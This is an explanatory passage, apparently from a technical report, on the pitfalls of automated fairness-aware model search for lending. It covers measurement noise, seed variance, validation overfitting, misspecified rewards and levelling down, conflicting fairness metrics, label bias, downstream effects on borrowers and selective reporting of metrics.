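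This is less severe than the table suggests, for two reasons. If the validation set contains unusually difficult cases from group B, every configuration's gap shifts in a similar way, and the agent's baseline removes most of that shift. Classifiers from the same search also tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers in pairs. On average, both classifiers in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Models from a large random hyperparameter search and from an architecture search were also very similar.

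In the lender's case, the most favorable of 200 independent errors would average about 11.5 points. If one of any two classifiers is right and the other wrong on only 10% of repayers, the average falls to about 6.4 points, which is still more than most fairness limits allow.

An agent also chooses new configurations in response to earlier scores. Mania and colleagues explain that for k models chosen in advance and n test cases, the largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n), but an adaptive strategy can raise it to √(k/n). With 500 models, the second figure is about nine times the first. This increase is a worst case, and heavily reused image benchmarks have shown little overfitting of this kind. But those benchmarks measure overall accuracy on thousands of images (50,000 for ImageNet), so they offer limited reassurance about a gap that depends on 100 people.

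### FaHaNa's 81 photographs

Sheng and colleagues report dark-skin accuracy for twelve networks in their main results table for FaHaNa, the search for small skin-disease networks. All twelve percentages are multiples of 1/81, which suggests that the test set contained 81 photographs of dark skin. They don't report the size of this group, but the inference is fairly safe because fewer than 1% of percentages with two decimal places are multiples of 1/81. A group of 162 would also fit, but only if all twelve networks had happened to get an even number right.

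| Network | Dark-skin accuracy | Correct out of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 58.02% | 47 |
| FaHaNa-Small | 61.73% | 50 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.43% | 53 |
| FaHaNa-Fair | 66.67% | 54 |

On this reading, FaHaNa-Small classifies three more photographs correctly than MobileNetV2, and FaHaNa-Fair classifies one more correctly than ResNet-50. A 95% confidence interval for FaHaNa-Small's accuracy on dark skin runs from about 51% to 72%.

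Comparing two networks on the same photographs is more precise than that interval suggests, because only photographs that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. In the best case for FaHaNa-Small, there were only three such photographs, and it got all three right. If the two networks were equally good, one of them would get all three right 25% of the time. The evidence would be even weaker if the lead were still three but the networks disagreed on more photographs, and a lead of one photograph is no evidence that either network is better.

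Larger differences in the table are more convincing. MnasNet 0.5 got 27 of the 81 right, 23 fewer than FaHaNa-Small, and the choice of photographs is unlikely to explain that. The benefit of adding dark-skin training data is also more convincing than FaHaNa-Small's lead, because it appeared in all six networks tested.

The comparison also has a selection problem. For each architecture, the table shows the fairest trained model that met the accuracy requirement, so an architecture with more training runs had more chances to get a lucky score. The paper gives no error bars or results from repeated searches. If the validation set had about as many dark-skin photographs as the test set, each one changed the agent's reward by about 1.2 points. The agent ran for 500 episodes on a reward with a standard error of more than 5 points.

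### Training again with a different seed

Training is also random. A number called the seed determines a neural network's initial weights and the order of its training data, so changing the seed alone can change the fairness gap.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks to predict income from US census data. They ran each setup 50 times with the same settings and data split. Their fairness measure, the average of the two equalized odds gaps between men and women, varied far more between runs than the F-score did.

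Most of the variation came from the order of the data. During training, the gaps of runs with the same data order but different initial weights had an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs with the same initial weights but different data orders. High-income women were the smallest group in the training data, and late in training the network changed its prediction for almost twice as large a share of them as of any other group.

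In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) varied how strongly a speech recognition model compresses audio before transcribing it. In a test with three compression levels and three seeds, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For the gaps by gender and age, compression accounted for about 90%. An agent tuning compression with one run per setting could therefore learn something about how compression affects the gender or age gap, but its rewards for ethnic fairness would mostly reflect the seed.

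The usual checks would not have revealed this. Across six seeds, the error rate on speech similar to the training data varied by only 0.04 points, while the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68. The usual 95% interval, calculated from a single run, was 1.76 points wide. Nearly quadrupling a test set of accented speech cut the interval to a ninth of its width but barely changed the variation between seeds.

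More varied training data helped. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training speech from 460 to 960 hours and added harder recordings, the seed mattered more than compression in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. All of these estimates are rough because they come from only six seeds.

A lucky seed can produce a classifier that really is fairer. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, researchers retrained models 5,000 times on each data sample and measured them on the full dataset, which removes most of the sampling error. The gap in approval rates often varied by about 20 points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. A lender can use the fairest of these models. However, the agent credits the settings for the smaller gap, and any improvement that came from the seed won't carry over when the lender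 retrains with those settings.

The same paper provides a stopping rule that puts an upper bound on how much fairness the lender can expect to gain by training one more model. In its experiments, each additional model after about the sixtieth narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. The rule requires the models to be independent draws from a fixed training procedure, which could include choosing hyperparameters at random. It therefore applies to random search but not to an agent that learns from earlier scores.

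### Overfitting to the validation set

A search can replace a good configuration with one that has a better validation score but does worse on new data. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed tuning runs and found no such loss in about 60% of those where tuning had found a real improvement. More data and repeated cross-validation made the problem rarer and milder. When it occurred, it was worse for searches scored on accuracy than on log loss, which uses the predicted probabilities.

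Schneider and colleagues did not study fairness measures. A fairness gap is probably more vulnerable to overfitting than accuracy is, because it also depends on yes-or-no decisions and is calculated from fewer people. The researchers found that learning from noisy scores doesn't necessarily make a search worse. Bayesian optimisation overfitted slightly more often than random search but less severely, and one of the two programs tested found configurations that did better on new data. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning agents.

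Direct evidence on fairness comes from the step before, where a model trains with a fairness penalty. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary training and three fairness methods on COMPAS, with gender as the group. In every case the gap was larger on new data than on the training data, especially when the training set was small. Some of the fairness methods doubled this difference compared with ordinary training. The paper also derives an upper limit on the expected difference, which depends on 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. A small group therefore raises the limit even if the other group is very large.

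*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) proves a related result for demographic parity. The measured gap reliably approximates the true gap if neither group is a very small share of the population and the model's adaptation to the particular people in the data is limited. A long search on one validation set may violate the second condition.

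*Navigating Ensemble Configurations for Algorithmic Fairness* (Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues, 2022) describes a search much like the lender's. Its automated tuner scored configurations by giving equal weight to performance and a ratio of approval rates. On records of violent reoffending for 3,377 people, the chosen configuration had an average ratio of 0.86, which passes the 80% rule. But the standard deviation was 0.13, so roughly a third of data splits would probably fail.

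### Repeated runs and cross-validation

The lender can reduce the noise by training each configuration several times. Suppose the choice of validation applicants gives a standard error of 4.2 points, as before, and the seed adds a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Scoring method | Training runs per configuration | Approximate noise in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 5.2 points |
| Five seeds, same validation set | 5 | 4.4 points |
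| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 2.3 points |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 25 | 2.0 points |

Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts and trains five classifiers, each scored on the part left out of its training. It measures the gap more reliably here than five seeds do because it scores 500 repayers from group B instead of 100. Repeating it adds little, since it scores the same people again. The figures treat the five classifiers' errors as independent, which is a little optimistic.

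Using cross-validation in every episode would leave the agent with a fifth as many episodes. The lender could instead draw a new split between training and validation data for each episode. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) found that this greatly improved results for searches that use a single validation set, and often made them competitive with cross-validation. It should suit a REINFORCE agent, because the error from the split would vary between episodes and the agent's updates can average it out. No published experiment appears to have tested this with a fairness penalty. The recorded scores would be harder to compare, so the lender should rescore the best ten or twenty configurations by cross-validation before choosing one.

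For neural networks, Ganesh and colleagues suggest using a single training run to estimate how much the fairness gap varies between seeds, which takes less compute than training many models. They measured the gap after each of the last 200 passes through the data in one run, and the spread closely matched the spread across 200 separate runs. This method works only once accuracy has settled.

Averaging several models in the final classifier can also reduce instability. Feffer and colleagues tested bagging, which trains many copies of a model on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. It roughly halved the instability of the approval ratio when they had first adjusted the data for fairness.

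### Confidence bounds in the reward

A lender with a limit on the gap could require more than a low measurement. It could calculate an upper confidence bound and compare that with the limit:

upper bound = measured gap + 1.96 × standard error

With 100 repayers in group B and 1,000 in group A, the bound is at least 8.2 points even if the measured gap is zero, so no configuration could meet a 5-point limit. If group A stays ten times as large, the lender needs about 270 repayers in group B to accept a measured gap of zero, and about 750 to accept a measured gap of 2 points.

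Using the bound in an ordinary weighted penalty changes little. Every configuration is scored on the same number of people, so the standard errors are similar and every reward falls by about the same amount. The agent's baseline then cancels most of that drop. The bound matters when the reward sets a limit on the gap, because the agent must then find configurations whose measured gap is well below that limit.

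A 95% bound is also valid only if the classifier was chosen without looking at the data used to calculate the bound. To cover 200 classifiers fixed in advance, the lender would have to replace 1.96 with about 3.66, which would raise the minimum bound to more than 15 points. An agent's classifiers aren't fixed in advance, so even that correction doesn't strictly apply.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, avoid this problem by splitting the data. Their method recodes personal data so that any classifier trained on the recoded version should have a small demographic parity gap. It works like this:

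1. The program uses the first part of the data to choose a way of recoding.
2. It trains an adversary on the same part to predict each person's group from the recoded data, as a stand-in for the least fair classifier anyone could build.
3. It measures the adversary's gap on the second part and calculates an upper confidence bound.
4. It returns the recoding if the bound is within the user's limit, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

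On three datasets, six competing methods either broke the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less well. The guarantee assumes that the adversary is close to the worst possible one. A lender testing one finished classifier doesn't need an adversary and can apply steps 3 and 4 directly.

### An untouched audit set

In the lender's case, the second part of the data is the audit set. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) shows why it has to be separate. If no two applicants are identical, some decision rule will always have perfect accuracy on one existing dataset and no gap on another. The rule can do this by treating the people in each dataset differently, but it would be useless for new applicants.

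The audit set needs enough people from the smaller group, which leaves fewer for training and validation. Schneider and colleagues describe an earlier study in which holding back extra data just to select the final configuration made results worse. The lender should therefore use cross-validation to choose the configuration and hold back only the audit set.

If the lender plans to retrain the classifier regularly, it should also audit several seeds, because results can vary between them. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) tested for changes in demographic parity between ethnic groups across seven legal articles, using five seeds and a 95% interval for each result. In one version of the test, one seed showed an apparent change for four of the articles, while each of the others did so for one or two. No article showed a change consistently,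 and the paper concludes that there was no detectable effect.

An audit set is reliable only the first time it is used. If the classifier fails and the lender searches for another, the audit result has influenced the search, and the set begins to act as a validation set. A lender that wants up to three attempts can decide this beforehand and use the same stricter bound for each, 2.39 standard errors instead of 1.96. If all three fail, it needs new data for another audit.

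## What the reward leaves out

Even if the lender could measure every fairness gap exactly, a classifier with a high reward could still be unfair, because the agent learns only from the quantities in the reward formula. A harm that changes neither the accuracy nor the measured gap has no effect on the search.

### Misspecified rewards and reward hacking

A reward is misspecified if it ranks classifiers differently from how the lender would rank them with full information. Reward hacking can follow when a program maximises such a reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe it as optimising an imperfect stand-in, or proxy, with poor results on the true reward. Writing J(π) for the average reward of a policy π, they call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

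J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

So moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, a worse result never scores higher than a better one. If it earns a point only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer those two clean. A reward can safely leave something out only if what is omitted can't outweigh what is included.

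Skalse and colleagues proved that this test is extremely strict when a policy may choose at random. Two rewards pass only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant. The lender's agent has a random policy, so the theorem applies to it:

| Configuration | True value | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both columns rank the configurations in the same order. But a policy that always picks configuration 2 has an average reward of 0.78 and a true value of 0.62, while a policy that splits its choices between configurations 1 and 3 has 0.70 for both.

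This matters less to the lender because it uses one classifier from the record, not the policy itself. For a finite set of options, useful proxies that pass the test do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result with a correction that, for a search like the lender's, requires at least three configurations. The result shows that a safe proxy exists, but not how to write one.

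*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a less strict definition, which starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains, such a proxy is hackable if its best policy does worse on the true reward than a reference policy. The lender's natural reference is the classifier it would get by tuning for accuracy alone. The fairness penalty has backfired if the search returns a classifier that serves applicants worse than that one.

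In levelling down and the constant classifier, the agent gets a higher reward by making decisions worse. The reward also fails to account for biased labels, unmeasured subgroups and later effects on borrowers. Harm of these kinds does not raise the reward in itself, but the agent will select settings that cause any amount of it if they score even slightly higher.

### Levelling down

Suppose the reward is average accuracy minus c times the accuracy gap between groups A and B, which are the same size. One classifier is right about 90% of group A and 80% of group B, so its reward is 0.85 − 0.10c. Another is right about 78% of each group, so it has no gap and its reward is 0.78. When c is above 0.7, the second classifier has the higher reward, although it is less accurate for both groups.

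The problem starts at an even lower weight. Let H be the accuracy for the better-served group, L the accuracy for the other group, and q the better-served group's share of applicants. Then

R = qH + (1 − q)L − c(H − L) = (q − c)H + (1 − q + c)L

If c is greater than q, raising H lowers the reward. With groups of equal size, an agent can therefore increase its reward by making the classifier worse for group A when c exceeds 0.5, provided that the classifier doesn't get too much worse for group B. If the better-served group makes up only 20% of applicants, the threshold is 0.2. The skin-disease searches had weights in this range, and Muffin's loss of accuracy for one group may be an example of this effect.

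Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticise fair machine learning for treating strict equality as the default. They argue that researchers don't do the measurement, reporting or analysis needed to justify levelling down in practice. They propose "levelling up" instead, which sets minimum acceptable rates for every group. The objection is especially strong in medicine, where Tan and colleagues argue that sacrificing a model's performance for a patient group in the name of fairness violates the duties to do good and avoid harm.

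Philosophers have a similar debate about whether equality is valuable when it benefits nobody. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) describes the standard egalitarian reply, which values equality alongside other goods, so that a loss of welfare can outweigh a gain in equality. The article finds this reply inadequate. The lender's reward has the same structure, with accuracy as the other good. It prevents levelling down only if c is small enough, and the formula doesn't limit c.

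There is still a case for accepting some loss to reach parity. If both groups bid for the same houses, easier credit for group A pushes up prices for group B. Fewer loans to A could then help B even if B's own approvals stay the same. Someone might also hold that a public body must provide a service that works equally well for everyone, even if the total benefit is smaller. But these arguments depend on the setting, and they don't justify making the tradeoff unknowingly through the choice of a penalty weight. In the lender's example, it's hard to see what either group gains from more wrong decisions.

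### Floors and worst-group terms

The lender can change the reward so that levelling down no longer pays. Take the two classifiers above and add two more:

| Classifier | Group A | Group B | Gap | Reward at c = 1 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 0.750 | 80% |
| Levelled down | 78% | 78% | 0 points | 0.780 | 78% |
| Compromise | 86% | 83% | 3 points | 0.815 | 83% |
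| Better for both | 91% | 82% | 9 points | 0.775 | 82% |

At a penalty weight of 1, the levelled-down classifier has a higher reward than the one that improves accuracy for both groups. Requiring a minimum overall accuracy of 75% would exclude the constant classifier but not the levelled-down one.

A separate accuracy floor for each group would limit how much accuracy any group could lose. Tan and colleagues define "fairness without harm" as requiring that no group's error exceed its error under a baseline model trained without a fairness intervention. Only the last classifier meets that condition. A lender willing to accept a limited loss for group A could set the floors at 85% for A and 80% for B, which would also allow the compromise.

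Tan and colleagues turn the idea into a selection rule. If any candidates improve accuracy for both groups, they take the one with the smallest gap. If none do, they look for a candidate that helps the worse-off group but harms the other. If every candidate harms both groups, they choose the one closest to the baseline and ignore the gap, because a model that guesses at random can have a very small gap.

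A poorly tuned baseline model gives low floors that almost any candidate can pass. Tan and colleagues therefore record the best accuracy that any baseline candidate reached for each of the two groups, and choose the candidate whose pair of accuracies is closest to those two figures.

Another option is to reward the accuracy of the worst-served group:

R = min(accuracy in A, accuracy in B)

Rewarding the accuracy of the worse-served group ranks the compromise first and the levelled-down classifier last. But it gives no credit for accuracy in the better-served group, so accuracies of 90% and 83% would receive the same reward as 83% and 83%. Adding a small multiple of average accuracy to the reward breaks the tie.

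Accuracy may also be the wrong metric to protect. A creditworthy applicant cares about getting a loan, so the lender could set floors on true positive rates as well. Weerts and colleagues point out that a search can equalise false positive rates by raising the lower rate to match the higher one, which usually doesn't help the worse-off group.

### Fairness measures that conflict

No reward can bring every gap to zero in most lending problems. The reason is arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that repays, and V the share of approved applicants who repay. Counting the approvals gives

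V = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Rearranging,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × TPR

Alexandra Chouldechova used this relationship in 2017 to show that groups with different values of p can't have the same V, TPR and FPR unless the predictions are perfect or the case is trivial. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B repay. If, in both groups, the classifier approves 75% of repayers and 90% of approved applicants repay, it must approve 33.3% of defaulters in A and 5.6% in B. If the lender instead approves 75% of repayers and 33.3% of defaulters in both groups, only 60% of approved applicants in B repay, compared with 90% in A.

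Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result, that calibrating scores within each group conflicts with equalized odds except in special cases, such as equal repayment rates or perfect prediction. Scores are calibrated if, among people given a 70% chance of repaying, 70% do repay, and likewise for every other value. *Spanning in and Spacing out?* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) defends replacing calibration with a condition called spanning, which requires a group's true repayment rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores given to its members. That avoids the impossibility, but scores of 10% and 90% would meet the condition for group B however badly they predicted who repays, so a lender would probably want a stronger condition.

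Even when two groups repay at the same rate, a small gap on one fairness measure can coexist with a large gap on another. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) prove that a demographic parity gap of zero is compatible with an equal opportunity gap of any size. In the extreme case, half of each group repays, and the classifier approves all the repayers and no defaulters in group A, and all the defaulters and no repayers in group B. Both approval rates are 50%, so the demographic parity gap is zero, but the equal opportunity gap is 100 percentage points.

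Their experiments on Adult show a milder version. They trained models to withstand small harmful changes to the inputs, with and without a limit on the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. The table gives the results on unaltered data. Positive figures mean men have the higher rate.

| Model | Limit | Positive predictions, men minus women | True positive rate, men minus women |
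|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No | 18.5 points | 17.3 points |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 9.1 points | −3.0 points |
| Small neural network | No | 18.3 points | 8.7 points |
| Small neural network | Yes | 10.0 points | −8.7 points |

In the neural network, the equal opportunity gap stayed the same size but changed direction. A reward based on the gap's absolute value would have shown no change, although women now had the higher true positive rate instead of men. The reversal required women's rate to gain more than 8.7 points on men's, and part of such a gain can come from a fall in men's rate. Rivas and Frank did find some levelling down. The results are averaged over only three seeds, and the true positive differences have standard deviations of about 5 points, so the direction of the smaller reversal is uncertain.

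Measures of fairness to individuals can also conflict with group measures. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) edited photographs of faces to change the person's apparent sex and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. A training method that penalised changed answers reduced them from 10.3% to 2.5% of cases on celebrity photographs, but the equalized odds gap grew from 47.1 to 51.0 points. The researchers attribute the conflict to features such as hair length, which correlate with sex in the photographs but stay the same in the edited versions. A classifier that relies on hair length can therefore pass the individual test and still treat the groups differently.

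The lender can include several measures in the search and set a limit for each. That prevents the search from reducing one gap while another grows unnoticed, but the formula above still rules out some combinations of limits. The lender then has to decide which errors matter most. Wrongly rejecting people who would repay is an obvious candidate, but a lender worried about unaffordable debt might give more weight to the false positive rate.

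### Subgroups nobody measured

Matching the rates for each characteristic separately can hide large gaps between people who share two of them. In this example, each of the four groups has the same number of applicants:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% approved | 40% approved | 60% |
| Women | 40% approved | 80% approved | 60% |
| Both sexes | 60% | 60% | 60% |

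The demographic parity gap is zero for both sex and age, yet younger women are half as likely as younger men to get a loan. Kearns and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2018 and showed that finding a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from people's characteristics slightly better than guessing. The lender could therefore train a second model to find such a rule. In this example, that would quickly reveal that younger men and older women are favoured.

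If the penalty covers only sex and age separately, an agent could move towards such a pattern, because the pattern narrows both measured gaps. The most direct fix is to include combinations of attributes in the penalty. *HAMLET4Fairness* (Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari, 2026) considers combinations when searching over whole pipelines. It forms every combination of the sensitive attributes that the user lists and flags pipelines that discriminate against any of them. It also splits the data so that each part keeps the same mix of groups. But two sexes, five age bands and four ethnic groups make 40 combinations, and some will have very few members.

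A lender may not know its applicants' groups at all. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, propose a method for this case. One model learns to divide people into groups from their other features, and each group gets its own classifier. Two conditions define success:

- Each group's classifier is at least as accurate for that group as a single classifier for everyone.
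- No group would get better accuracy from another group's classifier.

This guards against harm without requiring equality, so groups with accuracies of 95% and 70% could satisfy both conditions. The learned groups don't have to correspond to sex or ethnicity, so the lender can't use the method to check whether it treats women or a particular minority fairly.

### Labels that are wrong for one group

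Most fairness gaps are calculated from recorded outcomes, which may be less accurate for one group. Weerts and colleagues give the example of arrest records, which cover only some crime and can reflect biased policing. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting the cost of their treatment as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs.

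Suppose the lender's data covers 100 people in each group. In group A, 80 would repay, and the records are right. In group B, 50 would repay, but the records wrongly list 10 of those as defaulters. Compare a classifier that reproduces the records exactly with one that approves exactly the people who would repay:

| | Copies the records | Approves everyone who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded accuracy | 100% | 95% |
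| Recorded accuracy gap | 0 points | 10 points |
| True equal opportunity gap | 20 points | 0 points |
| Demographic parity gap | 40 points | 30 points |

When the penalty uses the accuracy gap, the first classifier's reward is 1 and the second's is 0.95 − 0.10c. The unfair classifier scores higher at every penalty weight, and a heavier fairness penalty increases its lead. An audit set with the same errors would confirm the wrong choice.

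Demographic parity doesn't use recorded outcomes, so penalizing its gap instead changes the rewards to 1 − 0.4c and 0.95 − 0.3c. The better classifier then earns the higher reward once c exceeds 0.5. This is the best argument for demographic parity when a lender distrusts its labels. But at a high enough weight, the agent can also gain by approving people in group B who really would default, or by rejecting people in group A who would repay.

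Weerts and colleagues therefore advise against enforcing demographic parity without careful thought about how the data were produced. They give an extreme example from Dwork and others, in which an employer equalises interview rates for men and women by inviting the least qualified women, few of whom would pass the interview. The interview rates would satisfy demographic parity without leading to more jobs for women.

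No search method can detect label bias from the dataset alone. A program can warn the lender that repayment rates differ sharply between groups, as Weerts and colleagues suggest, but someone has to find out why. The lender could check a sample of recorded defaults against bank statements. It could also approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject, since it otherwise never learns whether they would have repaid.

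### What happens to borrowers later

A validation set records how people fared in the past, but not how the new classifier's decisions will change their lives. Using a model of a single round of lending, Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that demographic parity and equal opportunity can lower a group's average credit score in cases where a lender that only maximised profit would not.

To see how, suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone with a repayment probability r, the average change is

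75r − 150(1 − r) = 225r − 150

That is positive only if r is above two thirds. Now suppose the lender approves more and more people out of a group of 100, starting with those most likely to repay:

| People approved | Repayment chance of those added | Average score change across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 85% | +16.5 |
| 50 | 75% | +18.4 |
| 70 | 50% | +10.9 |
| 100 | 35% | −10.5 |

The first ten extra approvals raise the group's average score. Further steps towards parity lower it, and approving everyone leaves it lower than it was before the extra approvals. If the other group's approval rate were 70%, a strong demographic parity penalty would push the lender well past the best point.

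The lender could add the expected score change to the reward. The reward would then depend on two new estimates, and changing them can change which loans appear to help. If a default lowered the score by only 75 points, a loan would raise the expected score of anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. A credit score also isn't the same as wellbeing, since a loan that pays for urgent repairs may be worth the risk to the borrower's score.

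A classifier's decisions also affect the data for the next search. Weerts and colleagues warn that a deployed system can reinforce bias by shaping what gets recorded. A lender that rarely approves people in group B collects little evidence that they repay, so its next classifier may reject them as well. The only direct way to check for this is to monitor borrowers after the classifier goes into use.

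### Choosing a flattering measure after the search

Developers can also make a classifier look fair by choosing the fairness measure after they have seen the results. The loan model that made 55 mistakes in 200 decisions had an accuracy gap of 5 points and an approval-rate ratio of 0.89, which passes the 80% rule. Its gap among defaulters was 15 points. Developers could leave that gap out of a report without saying anything false.

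Four measures, three ways of dividing ages into bands, and a choice between the largest and the average difference give 24 results for one classifier. A shortlist of 20 classifiers gives 480 results to choose from. An audit set doesn't prevent selective reporting, because each result can be accurate on its own.

In 2024, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern ran a multiverse analysis, which repeats a study under every combination of plausible choices, on models that predicted who had public health insurance. The same model could get very different fairness scores depending on how it was evaluated, so a developer could present a discriminatory model as fair by changing only the evaluation.

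Selective reporting of this kind could have hidden the conflicts described above. Reporting only the positive prediction rates from Rivas and Frank's neural network would have shown a gap cut almost in half, and reporting only the results for the edited photographs in Jung and colleagues' experiment would have shown a large improvement in fairness.

Developers can do this without bad intentions. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) notes that there is little guidance on which fairness techniques suit which contexts, so a team can usually find a respectable reason for choosing the measure that favours its model. The lender can remove much of that freedom by writing down the groups, measures and limits before the search begins. It should then publish the results for all of them, with the true and false positive rates for each group. If a new measure matters later, the lender can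 add it openly and keep the old ones in the report.

The choice of measure has had legal consequences for US lenders. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. A lender that shows a business need can still lose if another model would meet that need with less harm, so lenders have a reason to search for less discriminatory models. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from the rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015 under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Some states also have their own rules. A lender therefore needs current legal advice for each product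 and state, even if its model scores well in the search. Weerts and colleagues caution against treating fairness metrics loosely based on legal texts as equivalent to the law.

### Decisions that people have to make

Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness cannot be automated, although automated searches can help people work on it. Some of the most important choices come before the search. For example, a city could use machine learning to detect fraud in welfare claims, or to find people who qualify for welfare and haven't applied. Even a perfectly tuned fraud detector would reflect the city's choice to look for fraud rather than for eligible people.

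A search over tree depths and regularisation strengths also leaves out choices about what happens after a prediction. A court could send people classed as high-risk to a community programme instead of jail, which would make a false positive less damaging without changing the classifier. The lender could offer a smaller loan to applicants near the threshold.

Weerts and colleagues also worry that users will trust an automated system too much and adopt its suggestion with less scrutiny than they'd give a model they built themselves. They recommend deliberate friction, such as prompts to stop and examine a result. A search that returns a Pareto frontier adds some friction because someone has to choose from it. That person needs to see the accuracy and error rates for each group, because on a chart of average accuracy against the gap, the levelled-down classifier with 78% accuracy for both groups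 can look like a reasonable option for a lender that cares a lot about fairness.

HAMLET4Fairness gives people a larger role. Experts write rules about which steps a pipeline must or must not include, and the program searches within them. It then looks for patterns in the results and proposes new rules, such as correcting the data for bias before selecting features. The experts can accept a rule, reject it or run another search to get more evidence. If two rules conflict, the program applies neither until someone decides between them. This makes disagreements visible, but the system still depends on the experts listing the right groups and choosing a suitable measure.

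The usual test datasets can't show whether any of this makes decisions fairer in practice. Weerts and colleagues list nine studies of fairness-aware automated searches, each using one to four datasets. The datasets included Adult, German credit and COMPAS. They argue that doing well on COMPAS has no established connection to better outcomes in criminal justice, and refuse to endorse such benchmarks as evidence of progress in fairness. Researchers can still use the benchmarks to compare search methods if they say clearly that this is what they are testing.
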